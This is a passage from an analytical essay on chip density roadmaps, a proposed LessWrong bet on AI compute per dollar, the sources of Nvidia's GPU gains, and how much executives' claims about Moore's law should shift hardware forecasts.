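Gate pitch multiplied by cell height is a standard measure of logic area. The dimensions below are imec's, as reported by Tom's Hardware.

| Node | Date | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Tracks | Logic density (N2 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2025 | 48 | 132 | 6 | 1 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 5.5 | 1.22 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 | 98 | 5.5 | 1.54 |
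| A7 | 2033 | 42 | 80 | 4.5 | 1.89 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 | 64 | 4 | 2.36 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 3 | 3.25 |

The cell heights agree with other published figures. Six tracks of 22 nanometres each give a height of 132 nanometres. PC Gamer reported 21 nanometres for A14, and five and a half tracks of that size give 115.5 nanometres. The result for A14 is also almost the same as the 1.23-times gain in logic density that TSMC promises for its own A14.

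From N2 to A3, density rises by a factor of (48 × 132) ÷ (39 × 50), or 3.25, in 13 years. At that rate, it doubles in 13 × 0.693 ÷ 1.179, or 7.6, years and grows about 9.5% a year. At Moore's 1975 pace of doubling every two years, it would rise about 90-fold in the same period.

Finer dimensions provide less than half of this gain. Gate pitch contributes a factor of 1.23. Cell height contributes a factor of 2.64, which is the product of 2 from halving the number of tracks and 1.32 from placing the wires closer together. If CFETs or backside power turn out to be too expensive, most of the remaining gain will be lost.

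imec also expects the fastest progress last. Density doubles in about ten years at the rate from N2 to A14, which chipmakers are already developing. Between A5 and A3, in the late 2030s, it would double in five or six, with transistors that nobody has yet made in quantity and possibly a further generation of lithography machines.

A whole chip will gain less density than its logic does. Chip density will double about every 12 years if memory and analogue circuits lag behind logic as much as they did between N5 and N2, or about every 9 years if they lag only as much as TSMC promises for A14. imec's layouts shrink the SRAM cell by 22% between A14 and A10, which supports the smaller lag, at least for that step.

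### The usual size of the errors

Roadmap dates have mostly been too early. In 2015 the ITRS predicted a 10-nanometre half-pitch in six years, but it will probably take 13. In 2020 the IRDS predicted 8 nanometres in eight years, and the later edition changed that to 13. imec's predicted wait for A7, counted from 2022, has grown from eight years to 11, and its wait for CFETs from ten to 14. These waits are 1.4 to 2.2 times as long as first forecast. Several are still forecasts, so the final delays could be longer.

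Predictions of when progress would end have also been too early, partly because steps that take longer than planned delay the last one. The 2015 ITRS projected that wires would reach their final size in 2024. The 2020 IRDS projected a larger final size, reached in 2028. A later edition moved that size to 2033 and added a smaller one after it.

Roadmaps may not always err towards early dates. *Looking to the Future*, an article on the last ITRS, compared some much older predictions with the chips of 2016 and found that process nodes had advanced slightly faster than predicted.

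If the 12 years planned from 2026 to 2038 took 1.4 times as long, the smallest of the delays above, A3 would arrive in about 2043. Logic density would then double every ten to eleven years, close to the rate TSMC has promised between N2 and A14.

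## A proposed bet on computing per dollar, and what it shows about AI hardware forecasts

Process nodes and roadmaps describe density, but AI forecasters usually want to know how much computing a dollar will buy. In April 2023 two people who disagreed about Moore's law nearly made a bet on that. They never agreed on terms, and who would be ahead in late 2026 depends on those terms. Computing per dollar has improved faster than the bet required if we count the short number formats that new AI chips are optimised for, but Nvidia's newest systems have fallen behind that pace at a fixed 16-bit precision.

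### The exchange on LessWrong

In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, a post on LessWrong, an internet forum where people discuss AI and forecasting, Cannell (2023) disputed Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction that an AI would rapidly improve itself and wipe out humanity. Jacob Cannell, who ran a marketplace for renting graphics processors, thought one obstacle was that hardware had little room left to improve. He wrote that the chipmaker TSMC was "approaching the limits of circuit miniaturization".

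Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that buyers care about computing per dollar, and that raising density had been the best way to increase it. He cited studies in which graphics processors were still improving at roughly the old rate. Cannell answered that smaller transistors had driven the past gains. He thought designers had few ways left to improve chips, such as arithmetic with shorter numbers. He also relied on Jensen Huang's statement that Moore's law was dead.

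Habryka offered him $1,000 at even odds. He first predicted that computing per dollar would double every two to three years, then simplified this to growth faster than a doubling every three years, over six years. That threshold is 26% a year, or a fourfold gain by April 2029.

Cannell said he might accept the bet, but that they first had to agree on what counted as an operation, which products qualified and how to calculate prices. He preferred a standard rental price that included electricity. They never settled these points, and the bet did not happen.

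Cannell later explained that his claim had been about density, which he called a major input to computing per dollar but a different thing. He expected some further progress in computing per dollar even after Moore's law ended. He also said he probably should have taken a bet limited to the flagship processors used for training AI, because Nvidia's H100 had offered "near zero improvement in flops/$" over the A100. (A flop is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part.)

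Cannell argued that Moore's law was nearing its end more because of energy than size. He estimated that density could still rise about 50-fold from TSMC's 4N process, but that the energy needed to switch a transistor could fall only by a factor of about 2.5. If transistors shrink without using much less energy, a chip needs expensive cooling, or more of it has to stay switched off at any moment. Still, by his estimate, density could keep rising slowly, at 7% a year, for almost 60 years.

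### Who would be ahead

The table applies several possible definitions. The required gain in each row is what a doubling every three years would have produced over that row's period.

| Measure of computing per dollar | Period | Gain | Required gain | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average AI chip sold, Epoch AI's measure | spring 2023 to end of 2025 | 2.7 times | 1.8 | Habryka |
| Average AI chip sold, GB300 adjusted to 16 bits | spring 2023 to end of 2025 | 2.2 times | 1.8 | Habryka |
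| H100 to Rubin, 8-bit | spring 2023 to end of 2026 | 3.0 to 3.9 times | 2.3 | Habryka |
| H100 to Rubin, 16-bit | spring 2023 to end of 2026 | 1.4 to 1.8 times | 2.3 | Cannell |
| Renting an H100 | late 2023 to October 2026 | 2.4 times | 2.0 | Habryka |
| Renting an H100, then a B200, 16-bit | late 2023 to November 2026 | 1.6 times | 2.0 | Cannell |

The broadest data come from Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates how many AI chips of each type companies sell and what buyers pay. It divides the combined performance of the chips sold in each quarter by the money spent on them, after adjusting for inflation. Performance means a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long has the same measured performance.

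By this measure, computing per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36 to 66%. Even the bottom of that range is well above Habryka's 26%. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, while most buyers were still paying for H100s. Computing per dollar then roughly doubled each year as they moved to Blackwell. If the bet had ended after one year, Cannell would have won.

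According to Epoch AI's figures, the H100 offered about 27% more performance per dollar than the A100 in early 2023, since it was 3.2 times as fast at 2.5 times the price. Cannell was too harsh in calling the gain "near zero", but the chips launched two years apart, so it amounts to only about 13% a year.

The measure still includes some effects of using shorter numbers. Halving the length of a number usually doubles a chip's speed, but the Blackwell Ultra processor in Nvidia's GB300 system is about three times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones. Epoch AI's performance figure for the GB300 appears to use the 4-bit speed, which makes it about 50% higher than a 16-bit measure would. Correcting for that lowers the average gain from 2.7 times to 2.2 times, or about 37% a year, which would still win the bet.

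The average also includes Google's and Amazon's chips, priced at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners. By this measure, Google's TPU v6e has 2.5 times the performance per dollar of the GB300, partly because the GB300's price includes Nvidia's profit, while the TPU's excludes Google's. The performance per dollar of Nvidia's chips alone roughly doubled at 16-bit precision between spring 2023 and the end of 2025, narrowly ahead of the bet.

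The series ends in 2025, before Rubin. Nvidia does not publish list prices for its racks of 72 processors, but a source quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets* puts a GB200 rack at $2.8 million to $3.4 million and a Rubin rack at $5 million to $7 million. At the midpoints of those ranges, a Rubin rack costs 1.9 times as much. According to SemiAnalysis, a Rubin processor is about 3.5 times as fast as a GB200 at 4 and 8 bits, but only 1.6 times as fast at 16. A dollar therefore buys about 80% more 8-bit computing with a Rubin rack than with a GB200 rack, but about 17% less 16-bit computing.

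Other price estimates for Rubin are higher. Morgan Stanley's figure of $7.8 million, reported in PC Gamer's *A single Nvidia Vera Rubin rack is estimated to cost $7,803,148*, gives the lower end of each range in the table. Bernstein's estimate of $9.1 million, reported in Zafar's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*, would reduce the 8-bit gain since the H100 to about 2.6 times, which would still put Habryka ahead. Part of the increase is for storage rather than computing, about $1 million per Rubin rack according to Tom's Hardware.

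A 16-bit test is no longer the fairest standard, because it ignores much of what Nvidia's customers are paying for. Nvidia has given much more of Rubin's circuitry to shorter numbers, presumably because customers want it there. But a customer whose program needs 16-bit numbers can't use that circuitry. On a reasonable reading of the offer, Habryka is ahead. The average chip sold at the end of 2025 provided 2.7 times as much computing per dollar as in spring 2023, and that figure would need to grow only about 12% a year to reach four times the 2023 level by April 2029.

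### Why rental prices give a different answer

Cannell wanted to use rental prices. These helpfully include the cost of power, cooling and the rest of the machine, but they also rise and fall with demand for AI.

IntuitionLabs reports that SemiAnalysis's index for renting an H100 fell from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to $2.83 in February 2026. SemiAnalysis's *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes the index as a weighted average of prices from cloud companies, marketplaces and surveys. By October 2026, an index based on actual transactions stood at $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A dollar then rented 2.4 times as much time on the same processor as it had about three years earlier, and doubling would have been enough to keep pace with the bet.

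The article also gives a median advertised price of $3.53. Using that price reduces the gain to 1.9 times and puts Cannell slightly ahead. Late 2023 is also a doubtful starting point, because H100s were scarce then and unusually expensive to rent.

A customer who rented the newest processor each time did worse. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the Blackwell B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November. That is 44% more than an H100 cost in late 2023, for about 2.3 times the 16-bit speed. The customer got 1.6 times as much computing per dollar at 16 bits, and would have got about 3.2 times as much by moving from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers.

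Using a single provider's prices avoids comparing different indices. From October 2026, the cloud company Nebius charged $4.50 an hour for an H100, $8.50 for a B200 and $9.50 for a B300, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. Compared with the H100, which was four years old by then, the B200 gave 20% more 16-bit computing per dollar at those rates, and the B300 gave only 8% more.

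Nebius had just raised all of these prices by 17 to 21%. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) found that the median price for the newest group of processors rose from $2.12 to $5.45 an hour between October 2024 and November 2026, although the mix of products on offer also changed. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compares renting a cluster of processors to buying drugs. Chips did not get worse during those two years, so a bet settled on rents in late 2026 would have depended largely on how badly AI companies wanted processors that month.

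Electricity would make little difference. NVIDIA says that a 100-megawatt data centre can hold 40,000 Rubin processors, which is 2.5 kilowatts per processor, including cooling and networking. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for each processor costs 25 cents an hour.

### Where the gains came from

The A100 of 2020 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and Rubin does 4,000 trillion, or 12.8 times as many. Part of that increase came from more transistors. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* gives Rubin 336 billion transistors, 6.2 times as many as the A100. By a rough estimate from published specifications, a little over 60% of the growth in transistor count, on a logarithmic scale, came from higher density, and the rest came from putting two large chips in a package.

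| Source of change, A100 to Rubin | Factor | Per year over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | 3.1 | 21% |
| More silicon in each package | 2.0 | 12% |
| 16-bit operations per transistor | 2.1 | 13% |
| **16-bit operations per processor** | **12.8** | **53%** |
| Price | about 6 | 35% |
| **16-bit operations per dollar** | **about 2.1** | **13%** |
| Extra speed from 8-bit numbers | 4.4 | 28% |
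| Extra speed from 4-bit numbers | 8.8 | 44% |

The price row is the least certain. It combines Epoch AI's implied prices for the A100 (about $12,000) and GB200 (about $37,000) with the 1.9-fold increase in rack prices from GB200 to Rubin. The last two rows are alternatives because a program uses either 8-bit or 4-bit numbers for a given calculation.

Cannell was right that density mattered, but he underestimated how many design tricks remained. Using fewer bits per number has been the largest technical source of gains. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) also identifies number formats, packaging and tensor cores as sources of improvement now that each new node brings smaller gains. Tensor cores are circuits that multiply blocks of numbers at once, which is most of the computation in running a neural network.

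Chipmakers can't keep getting such gains from shorter numbers for long. 4-bit numbers can be halved only twice more before they reach a single bit, and models tend to become less accurate as their numbers get shorter. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection to "Huang's law". They argue that it gives nearly double the rate of progress they find because it mixes precisions from 16 bits down to 4.

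Del Sozzo and colleagues collected data on 102 Nvidia data-centre processors released between 2007 and 2025. In their data, 16-bit operations per dollar of launch price grew 40.8% a year, well above Habryka's threshold. But Nvidia's hardware could not do 16-bit arithmetic before 2016, so they used the 32-bit speed for earlier processors. The trend therefore includes one halving of precision, which adds roughly 4% a year over the whole period. It also includes the introduction of tensor cores in 2017. Their 32-bit trend is 31.3% a year, which is also above the threshold.

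A long average can hide a recent slowdown. One forum commenter estimated that operations per square millimetre of chip were growing 1.35-fold a year at constant precision, with density contributing 1.25-fold and Nvidia's designs about 1.1-fold. The total almost exactly matches the change from the A100 to Rubin, over which 16-bit operations per square millimetre rose 6.4-fold in six years, or 1.36-fold a year. Density contributed less than estimated, about 1.21-fold a year, and design contributed more, about 1.13-fold.

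But the whole contribution from design came in one step, from the A100 to the H100. At 16 bits, the A100 performs about 5,800 operations per second per transistor, and the H100 about 12,400. Blackwell and Rubin both perform roughly 12,000. Since the H100, 16-bit operations per square millimetre have grown only 1.19-fold a year, all of it from higher transistor density. 8-bit operations per square millimetre have grown 1.44-fold a year, so Nvidia's designers were still making progress, but on calculations that use shorter numbers.

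The commenter expected operations per square millimetre to keep growing 25% a year until 2045, unless someone built human-level AI first. TSMC's announced nodes raise density by about 7% a year. To reach 25%, designers would have to add another 17% a year at constant precision, more than they averaged from the A100 to Rubin.

Peak operations also don't account for memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can fetch data. A processor often has to wait for data, especially when it runs a large language model for a few users at a time. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth per dollar grew only 7.8% a year. A customer whose work depends entirely on bandwidth would have seen less than a third of the annual improvement that Habryka predicted.

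Rubin does better on bandwidth, though by less than Nvidia first promised. SemiAnalysis put the gain over GB200 at about 2.8 times when Nvidia was quoting 22 terabytes per second. Nvidia now lists 19.2, which reduces the gain to about 2.4 times. Memory has also become much more expensive. Morgan Stanley estimates that it accounts for $2 million of the cost of a Rubin rack, 435% more than in a GB300 rack. Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*, reports that the cost of the processors rose 57%. Shortages of memory chips can therefore slow the growth of computing per dollar even when nothing has changed at TSMC.

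Nvidia gives a far more favourable comparison, saying that a Rubin rack produces tokens at one tenth of what they cost on a GB200 rack. That figure is for one model in a highly interactive setting, and it depends on bandwidth, networking and software as well as arithmetic. If Habryka and Cannell had agreed to measure tokens per dollar, the bet might have been over in one hardware generation.

### Cannell's forecast for energy

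In late 2021 Cannell made an energy forecast that is easier to score. Commenting on another LessWrong essay, he gave a 65% chance that ordinary AI processors would do about 10 times as many operations per joule by 2028, and a 10% chance of about 100 times as many. The essay's author was more pessimistic. The best comparison is with the A100, Nvidia's flagship at the time, whose fastest version uses 400 watts.

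| Processor | Power | 16-bit operations per joule | Relative to A100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 400 W | 0.78 trillion | 1 |
| H100 | 700 W | 1.4 trillion | 1.8 |
| Rubin | 1,800 W, reported | 2.2 trillion | 2.8 |

The H100 figure agrees with *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman, 2024). But from the A100 to Rubin, 16-bit efficiency grew only about 19% a year, and at that rate a tenfold gain will not come until well into the 2030s.

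The forecast has already come true if calculations with shorter numbers count. Rubin does about 12 times as many operations per joule at 8 bits, and 25 times as many at 4 bits, as the A100 does at 16 bits. The A100 could also do 8-bit arithmetic, though only with whole numbers, and Rubin's 8-bit gain over that is about sixfold.

Cannell should get credit for the tenfold gain, because in the same discussion he predicted that a factor of about 2 would come from better manufacturing and about 5 from low-precision arithmetic units. The hundredfold gain, which he thought unlikely, remains far off at any precision. Oddly, he told Habryka less than two years later that few low-precision tricks were left, even though his energy forecast had relied on them.

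### What slower density growth does to a forecast

Suppose two forecasters disagree only about density. One expects it to grow 25% a year, the rate Huang gave for Moore's law in April 2026, and the other expects the 7% implied by TSMC's announced nodes. After five years, density has risen 3.05-fold in the first forecast and 1.40-fold in the second, a ratio of about 2.2.

That is small compared with the current growth of AI computing. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. Since 2020, the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year, and the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year.

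The table shows how much computing would grow over five years. It assumes that current rates continue if density grows 25% a year and fall in proportion if density grows more slowly. In the last row, spending is constant and better design adds 10% a year.

| | Density grows 25% a year | Density grows 7% a year | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold | 98 times | 45 times | 1 year |
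| Computing used to train a leading model | 3,100 times | 1,400 times | 6 months |
| Computing bought with constant spending | 4.9 times | 2.3 times | almost 5 years |

The delay is the extra time the slower path needs to reach the faster path's five-year total. While spending is growing quickly, a forecaster who is badly wrong about density will misjudge when a given amount of computing arrives by a year or less. Once spending is constant, the same mistake leads to an error of almost five years, and the error keeps growing. A hundredfold increase would take about 14 years with fast density growth and 28 with slow.

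Spending can't keep growing at its recent pace indefinitely. Epoch AI's figures show that buyers spent $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, 56% more than a year earlier. At that rate, they would spend more than $500 billion a quarter by the end of 2030. The cost of training a leading model would rise more than 500-fold in five years if it kept growing 3.5-fold a year.

The calculation probably overstates how much density matters to buyers, because it assumes that a denser wafer costs no more. On recent nodes, higher wafer prices have cancelled most or all of the saving from greater density. The calculation may also understate the effect of a spending slowdown. Sales of AI chips help pay for research into better ones, so if sales stop growing, density and design may improve more slowly too.

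Competition could make up for some of this. If competitors forced Nvidia's margin down from 70% to 40%, a processor that costs $30 to supply would sell for $50 instead of $100, and computing per dollar of processor would double without any technical progress. That gain is nearly as large as the five-year difference between the two density forecasts, but it could happen only once. The percentage saving on a whole data centre would be smaller, since the buyer still has to pay for buildings, power and equipment from other suppliers.

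## How much an executive's statement should change a forecast

In 2023, Jacob Cannell argued that computing hardware had little room left to improve, and cited Jensen Huang's statement that Moore's law was dead as part of his evidence. Cannell gave reasons for trusting Huang on this subject, so his argument was better than a plain appeal to authority. It fails mainly because Huang was talking about performance and cost, while Cannell was making a claim about density. A slogan such as "dead" or "alive" should change a forecast only slightly, but a precise, checkable figure can change it a lot, especially if it disappoints the customers of the company that published it.

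### The argument from insider access

Cannell's argument has four premises.

1. Nvidia is one of TSMC's most important customers.
2. Huang therefore probably has some access to TSMC's confidential roadmap.
3. He is probably not lying when he says that Moore's law is dead.
4. His statement matches Cannell's own reading of TSMC's public roadmap and of industry research and gossip.

The first premise is true and the second probably is too, but a confidential roadmap covers only the next few years. In late 2026 a large customer had detailed information about what it could buy until about 2029. If customers could see about as far ahead in September 2022, when Huang made his best-known statement, he knew the details of processes up to about 2025. For later years he would have had TSMC's targets and his own extrapolation.

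On the third premise, thezvi, who owns Nvidia shares, thinks Huang makes self-serving arguments but doesn't usually make claims that anyone could prove false. He found some claims in Huang's April 2026 interview that came close to that, and he didn't believe Huang's account of selling scarce processors first come, first served. Still, Cannell was probably right that Huang wasn't lying about Moore's law.

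But Huang could be honest and Cannell still be wrong, because they defined the law differently. The graphics chips Huang was launching that week had 2.8 times the density of their predecessors, so the law still held at Nvidia by Cannell's definition.

The fourth premise reduces the value of Huang's statement, since Huang had read TSMC's public roadmap too. A forecaster who has already lowered a forecast because of that roadmap should adjust it again only for the private information behind Huang's statement.

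The executive knew little about density that outsiders didn't, because TSMC announces density gains years ahead, but he had wafer price quotes that they lacked. Someone forecasting the cost of a transistor therefore had more to learn from him than Cannell did.

### Likelihood ratios

The usual way to weigh evidence is to compare how probable it would be if a claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the claim's odds before the evidence by this ratio gives its odds after the evidence.

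Suppose an executive would say "Moore's law is dead" with probability 0.9 if it were true. Because the statement helps him sell something, he would also say it with probability 0.6 if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5, so a forecaster who started at even odds should move to 1.5 to 1, which is a 60% probability that Moore's law is dead.

Suppose a foundry publishes a density gain that disappoints its own customers. It might do so with probability 0.9 if progress were slow and 0.05 if it were fast. The likelihood ratio is 18, so the same forecaster should move to about 95% confidence that progress is slow. All these probabilities are illustrative.

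| Belief before | After the executive's "dead" (ratio 1.5) | After the foundry's figure (ratio 18) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 82% |
| 50% | 60% | 95% |
| 80% | 86% | 99% |

The same method gives the effect on a hardware forecast. A forecaster who gives equal odds to the two density forecasts compared earlier, a 3.05-fold gain in five years and a 1.40-fold one, expects a 2.2-fold gain on average. Her average falls to 2.1 after the executive's statement and to 1.5 after the foundry's figure.

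Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved that likelihood ratios rank evidence in the same order whatever the listener believed at the start. He calls a signal neutral if it is equally likely whatever the truth is. A statement that an executive would make in any case is therefore neutral and should not change a forecast, however much the executive knows.

We would learn much more if an executive who usually calls Moore's law dead stopped saying so than if he said it again. In the example above, the probability that he doesn't say it is 0.1 if the law is dead and 0.4 if it isn't. That likelihood ratio of one quarter would lower the probability that the law is dead from 50% to 20%.

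Repeating the statement adds little evidence. Huang's statements between 2017 and 2026 came from one man with the same products to sell, so they are far from independent. Five independent statements, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would have a combined ratio of 7.6 and raise an even prior to 88%. Agreement between Huang and AMD's Mark Papermaster is somewhat stronger evidence, though both were explaining high costs to an audience that had to accept those costs.

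Cannell's fourth premise can be put into numbers too. Suppose TSMC's public figures have already moved a forecaster from 50% to 80%. If Huang's statement rested on independent evidence and had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, it would move her to 86%. If he was only repeating what TSMC had published, she should stay at 80%. For density, she should probably stay close to 80%.

The hardest number to estimate is the probability that the executive would say the same thing if it were false. Past statements help a little. Huang first called the law dead in 2017, when he assumed that density was rising about 50% a year. TSMC's logic density then roughly doubled between 2018 and 2020, so his statement was wrong as a claim about density. Intel's executives kept calling the law alive while their 10-nanometre process was years late. A handful of cases can't establish a probability, but 0.6 doesn't look too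 high for either claim.

### Why vague statements are the credible ones

Economists call a statement cheap talk if neither making it nor its content directly affects what anyone gains or loses. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a speaker who knows more than the listener and wants the listener to act somewhat differently than the listener would if fully informed. In equilibrium, when each side correctly anticipates the other, the speaker in effect reveals only the range in which the truth lies. The statement is more informative when the two want similar things.

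*Lecture 4* (Wolitzky 2024), slides for a course at MIT, contains a formula that can be applied to a hypothetical chip executive who knows how much wafer prices will rise next year. His customers think any rise from 0 to 20% is equally likely. He wants them to believe the rise will be two percentage points larger than it will be, because that would help justify his own prices. If customers believed exact figures, he would add two points to each one, and they would learn to stop believing him.

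In the formula, each range must be eight points longer than the one below it, which is four times the bias. At most two ranges fit into 20 points, 0 to 6% and 6 to 20%. So the executive can credibly say only that the rise is "small" or "large", and customers will guess 3% or 13%. If the true figure is 6%, he would like them to believe 8%, which is halfway between the two guesses, so he has no reason to prefer either word. If his bias were five points or more, customers could learn nothing from him.

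"Dead" is much like "large" in this example, because it covers everything from a modest slowdown to a complete stop. "Small", which the executive would rather not report, covers a much narrower range, so customers learn more when he admits that the rise is small.

Wolitzky points out that talk conveys no information in some games, including those where the speaker wants the same answer to a yes-or-no question whatever the facts are. Huang was close to that position in 2022, when journalists asked him about a $1,600 graphics card, because he wanted buyers to accept the price whether or not his costs had risen.

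The simple model leaves out some things that make executives more honest. Huang speaks to the same investors and suppliers every year, and a reputation for false statements would hurt him. A seller can also be believable when comparing its own products. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller who truthfully says which of two goods is better raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Similarly, a customer might trust TSMC to say whether A16 or N2P suits its chip, provided TSMC earns about the same from both. Wolitzky questions how robust such results are, because even a slight preference for selling one product could determine what the seller says.

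### Verifiable claims and missing numbers

A statement is more informative if the listener can check it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller whose boxes each hold up to 100 apples. The seller can say as little as he likes but can't lie, because buyers will count the apples. If he says "at least six", there must be exactly six, since with seven he would have said "at least seven". If he says nothing, the box must be empty. Buyers assume the worst that fits the statement, so the seller does best to tell them everything.

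By this reasoning, readers should have been very suspicious of Intel's 2017 cost charts, which had no numbers on the cost axis. Intel would have gained by printing the numbers if they had been impressive. The safest conclusion was that costs had fallen by the smallest amount consistent with a downward line.

Grossman also explains why some statements can't work like this. His example is a doctor who says, "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", which nobody can verify, mainly because "best" is not specific enough. "Moore's law is dead" is also too vague to verify. Where quality is too hard to describe or check, Grossman suggests that a seller can offer a warranty on something buyers can observe. For example, a foundry that charged for each working chip instead of each wafer would be giving a warranty on its yield.

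The apple argument only partly applies to chip companies. Milgrom reached the same result for a salesman with several facts about his product, but he assumed that the buyer can detect any withholding, which outsiders often can't do. For example, TSMC has said only that its A12 process, due in 2029, will be "denser", and it may not yet know by how much. A company may also hide a good number to keep it from competitors.

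Buyers also have limited attention. Milgrom found that when a buyer can take in only a few facts, the salesman will report the best ones, so the buyer should assume that everything else is no better than the worst fact reported. In January 2026 Huang's keynote featured a fivefold gain in performance from Blackwell to Rubin. A sceptical viewer would have guessed that measures he left out had improved less. Based on later price estimates, 16-bit computing per dollar fell by about 17% from the Blackwell rack to the Rubin rack.

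People are not naturally this sceptical. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran an experiment in which one player could disclose information to another or withhold it. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, as the theory assumes they want to. But without repeated feedback, many receivers were too trusting of silence. Investors in chip companies get feedback slowly, because a new process takes years to arrive.

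### How accurate managers' forecasts are

Most research on executives' forecasts concerns earnings, so it is only indirect evidence about transistors. Hutton, Lee and Shu (2012), in *Do Managers Always Know Better?*, compared managers' forecasts of annual earnings per share with those of outside analysts. Managers were more accurate when earnings depended on their own actions, for example when the firm had unusually high inventories or spare capacity. Analysts were more accurate when earnings depended on the wider economy. For firms whose earnings moved with their industry, the two groups were about equally accurate.

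If this carries over to chips, Huang should have a clear advantage in forecasting Nvidia's next processor and little or none in forecasting the industry's progress. But Intel's executives misjudged the date of their 10-nanometre process by about two years, even though that date depended on their own engineers.

Longer-term forecasts are less accurate. *Managers' Forecasts of Long-Term Growth in Earnings*, a preliminary draft by Koo and Yeung, examines managers' forecasts of earnings growth three to five years ahead, made between 2001 and 2009. The average forecast was 15% a year, but actual growth averaged 3%. Over five years, earnings would double at the forecast rate but grow by only 16% at the actual rate. One likely reason for the gap is that managers relied too much on their companies' past growth. Over 70% of the firms made only one such forecast in the nine years, so investors had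 little chance to punish a bad forecast by ignoring the firm's next one.

Koo and Yeung found that forecasts above what analysts expected contained no new information on average. Forecasts below analysts' expectations did contain new information, although even these were too optimistic. This fits the cheap-talk example, in which the unwelcome report is more precise.

TSMC's disclosure that its newest memory cells had not shrunk is a much better example of informative bad news than Nvidia's statement that "Moore's law is dead", because TSMC had earlier promised a 1.2-fold gain in memory density. Nvidia's statement would be bad news if it came from TSMC, which sells manufacturing, but it is closer to a sales argument from Nvidia, which wants customers to value its designs and software.

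Executives are also too confident in their forecasts. In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey analysed more than 13,300 forecasts of stock-market returns that executives made over ten years. The executives gave ranges that should have contained the actual return 80% of the time, but only 36% of the ranges did. Those who were overconfident about the market were similarly overconfident about their own firms.

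If the errors follow a bell curve centred on the forecast, an 80% range that contains the right answer 36% of the time is too narrow by a factor of 2.7. An executive who is 80% sure that a process will arrive within a particular two-year period should widen that period to five and a half years. Production dates may be easier to forecast than share prices, so a factor of 2.7 is probably an upper limit for a process close to production. It looks about right for the industry roadmaps, whose longer forecasts mostly gave dates two to seven years too early.

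### What securities law deters

Investors can sue an American company for misleading them, but the law gives forecasts special protection. As the U.S. Code's *§ 78u–5* is worded, a company is not liable in a private lawsuit for a forward-looking statement if either it labels the statement as such and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or the investors fail to prove that the responsible executive actually knew the statement was false or misleading.

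The US legal protection for forward-looking statements covers management's plans for future products, so it applies to most statements about process nodes. An executive who is speaking can refer listeners to a document that contains the warnings. The provision creates no duty to update a forecast that turns out to be wrong. Its exceptions include statements made in an initial public offering and those in financial statements that follow standard accounting rules.

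Intel's investors tested this protection after the company's 7-nanometre process, later renamed Intel 4, ran late. *Intel Defeats Investor Appeal Over Missed Moore's Law Benchmark* (Bloomberg Law, 2024) reports that they accused Intel of falling behind Moore's law without telling shareholders. The trial judge, Davila (2023), set out the investors' allegations in *In re*. In October 2019 Intel said it was "on track" to launch its first 7-nanometre product in 2021. That December a technology website reported that Intel's internal roadmaps showed delays of at least a year for some products. In July 2020 Intel announced that the schedule had slipped by about six months and that yields were about a year behind target. Its shares fell 18% within days.

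Davila dismissed the case, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed with him in *In re* (2024). It held that saying a company is "on track" to meet a goal merely restates the goal. It found that the investors had not shown that Intel had missed a required checkpoint, or that any executive knew it would miss the date. The court accepted that the complaint described problems with the process and that the executives may have known about them, but it did not consider this enough to infer an intent to deceive.

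The ruling is not binding precedent, and the court did not find that Intel's statements were accurate. *Intel Beats Shareholder Lawsuit over $32 Billion Stock Plunge* (Stempel, 2025) reports that a later case ended the same way, with a judge dismissing a suit that accused Intel of concealing problems in its foundry business.

An executive can lawfully say "on track" while knowing about serious problems, so a forecaster learns almost nothing from it beyond the date the company had already announced. Statements about the present deserve more trust. If TSMC's chief executive says that a process entered volume production last quarter, he can't defend a false statement by calling it a forecast. The law has even less effect on "Moore's law is dead", since it is hard to see what fact an investor could prove false.

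### Spending and equipment as signals

Companies can also reveal what they believe through what they buy. Spending is harder to fake than talk, but it often has several explanations.

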